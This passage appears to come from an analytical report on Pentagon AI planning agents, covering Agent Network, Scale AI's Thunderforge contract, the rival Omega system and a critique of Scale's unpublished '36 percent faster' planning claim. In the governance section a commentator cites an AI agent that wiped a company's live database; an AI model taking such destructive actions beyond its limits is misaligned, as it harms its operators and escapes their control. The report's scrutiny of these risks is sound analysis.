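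Agents can often get around this limit. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign 20 ships to 20 tasks, far too many for a model to write out and compare. But if the staff can score each pairing of a ship and a task separately, an agent can run an ordinary optimization program that finds the best arrangement in a fraction of a second. Sikka's objection therefore applies mainly to agents that try to do the calculation themselves, though an agent that uses such a program may still set up the calculation wrongly.

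Defense One reports a more practical governance problem. An intelligence security official at the department, who wasn't part of Agent Network, said many offices were deploying agents and letting people build their own. The official was enthusiastic but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge, and according to Defense One, governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, cited a business whose agent had wiped a live database. He sees the danger as a confident agent without limits, a log or a person responsible for its decisions. But he also said he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

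The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and evaluation of Agent Network but gave no results at the launch. In November Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser for Army intelligence, said that AI had proved effective at recognizing targets, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He thought AI could speed up research and searches of data but not yet replace an analyst's judgment. Damchik wasn't discussing Agent Network, and a tool could present useful options without fully automating the analysis. But someone would still have to do some analysis first, such as deciding what a reported ship movement means.

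### Thunderforge in late 2026

By early December, Thunderforge was 21 months old and near the end of the 12 to 24 months that DIU allows for a prototype. Neither DIU nor Scale appears to have announced a follow-on production contract.

In May, the Pentagon raised an existing agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported. The agreement is meant to help sift through data and assist with decisions. Scale's Dan Tadross said the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal, which was then about eight months old. The agreement is separate from Thunderforge, because it is with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whereas DIU runs Thunderforge. OODA Loop's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, which repeats the news, also treats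 the two as separate, saying that Scale is "also working on" Thunderforge.

The Pentagon may spend less than the agreement's $500 million maximum. Any part of the department can send money through the agreement, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership To $500 Million*. Indo-Pacific Command could in principle pay Scale for planning agents this way without a Thunderforge production contract or a public announcement. The lack of an announced follow-on is therefore weak evidence that the commands don't want the software.

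There is also no sign that Thunderforge has reached other combatant commands. DIU had planned that expansion if the system met expectations, but Scale still named only the original two commands in its advertising in the autumn.

In October, Special Operations Command signed a prototype agreement worth up to $7.5 million with Smack Technologies, a Texas startup co-founded by Marine special operations veterans. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (2026) describes the company's product, Omega, as software for generating courses of action in joint campaigns, which makes Omega a fairly direct competitor to Thunderforge. Andy Markoff, Smack's chief executive, said commanders could use Omega to produce objectives, tactics and tasks as one linked plan, and to repair the plan "in seconds" when the situation changes.

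Omega depends much less on large language models. According to Markoff, it combines many small models for specific military subjects with older planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It uses outside language models only for a few narrow jobs. The older algorithms are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same plan. The small models can run at a headquarters that has lost its connection. Smack checks new data before training any model on it, because an enemy may plant false reports.

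This design would have made a ban like the one on Claude much less disruptive, since it relies little on any single outside model. It is probably also less flexible, because a small model trained on one subject may cope badly with an unusual request or a report in an unfamiliar format. Markoff is selling the product and gave no test results. The agreement means that the Pentagon is paying for at least two different ways of building a campaign planning tool and could compare them on the same problems. It doesn't mean that Special Operations Command compared Omega with Thunderforge and preferred it.

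### The 36 percent claim

In the autumn of 2026, Scale AI began promoting a figure for how much time agents save planners. Its sponsored advertisement on Defense One, headlined "Plan 36% Faster", offers an eBook and promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

A fuller version appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook. According to the digest, independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The digest presents this as Breaking Defense's reporting, but the item promotes Scale's eBook, so both outlets probably got the figure from Scale.

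The test doesn't appear to be public. Scale gives the eBook to people who fill in a form with details such as their employer, rank and job. The eBook may contain more than the advertising. No research organization seems to have published a study with this result under its own name.

The reported design has strengths. It included control groups, which the public accounts of Pacific Sentry don't mention, and measured quality as well as speed. The reported time seems to be for teams finishing a whole planning step, so it may include the time they spent checking and correcting the agents' work, which the fastest Air Force figures from 2025 left out. A 36 percent gain is also much easier to believe than a 400-fold gain.

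The public versions leave out too much to judge the reported 36 percent gain. They don't say who ran the test, who paid for the work, how many teams took part, or whether the members were students or experienced planners from the two commands. They also don't describe the task or say who scored the results and whether the scorers knew which teams had used agents. The digest gives the figure just after describing Thunderforge's work at the two commands, but none of the public versions say that the teams used Thunderforge.

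The number of teams could greatly affect how precise the result is. Suppose mission analysis takes 100 hours on average without agents, and that the times of similar teams typically vary by about 20 hours either way (a standard deviation of 20 hours). With four teams using agents and four working without them, a measured saving of 36 hours would have a margin of error of about 35 hours, so the true saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70 hours. With 20 teams in each group, the range would be roughly 23 to 49 hours, which would be convincing.

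"Equal to or higher" quality is also hard to interpret. A small test could easily fail to show that teams with agents did somewhat worse. The result also depends on how quality was scored. For the island example, a scorer could list the tasks that the order implies, such as opening a port and protecting the ships, and count how many each team found. An assumption that nobody wrote down, such as a neighbor's willingness to open its airfields, is harder to score, and an error in it might only show up weeks later, when the staff wargames its options.

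### What 36 percent faster means

The phrase could mean that the time falls by 36 percent, so that a 100-hour task takes 64 hours, or that the team's rate of work rises by 36 percent, so that the same task takes about 74 hours (100 / 1.36). The advertisement's wording about compressing time fits the first meaning, but it also applies the result to planning as a whole instead of mission analysis, so it isn't a reliable guide to what the testers measured.

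Mission analysis is one of the seven steps in the joint planning process. Assuming it takes a quarter of the total time, a 36 percent saving there would shorten the whole process by 9 percent (0.25 × 0.36).

| What "36 percent faster" means | 100 hours of mission analysis becomes | Whole process gets shorter by | Time saved on a two-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time falls by 36 percent | 64 hours | 9 percent | about 9 weeks |
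| Rate of work rises by 36 percent | about 74 hours | about 7 percent | about 7 weeks |
| The advertisement's claim about all planning | not stated | 36 percent | about 37 weeks |

Saving nine weeks would still be useful. The overall saving would be 18 percent if mission analysis took half of all planning time and about 5 percent if it took a seventh. For the advertisement's claim to hold, the agents would have to save proportionally as much time on the other six steps, including the commander's approval, where much of the delay comes from people needing to agree. Scale hasn't published timings for any of those steps.

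A test that stops at the end of mission analysis can't measure the effects on later steps. A more thorough analysis could save the staff from redoing a course of action based on a wrong fact, but a missed assumption could take up more time later than the agents had saved.

The result is also for mission analysis, whereas Scale stressed developing courses of action in January. Mission analysis takes judgment too, but much of it consists of finding facts and summarizing documents, which language models have been good at for years. A time saving there is therefore plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether agents help a staff think of a better plan.

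Scale AI sets a higher standard in its own 2026 policy paper, *Agentic Warfare—Wargaming & Experimentation*, where it complains of "too little comparative evidence" from AI wargaming. The paper has no exact date, so Scale may have written it before it had the 36 percent result. Scale may also have thought that one unpublished test wasn't enough, or didn't count as wargaming.

The paper recommends common scenarios, records of what the models did and shared rules for collecting data, to make different trials comparable. It proposes that the Joint Staff's J7 design the framework for comparisons, and that the Pentagon's AI office and operational testing office be responsible for the testing standards.
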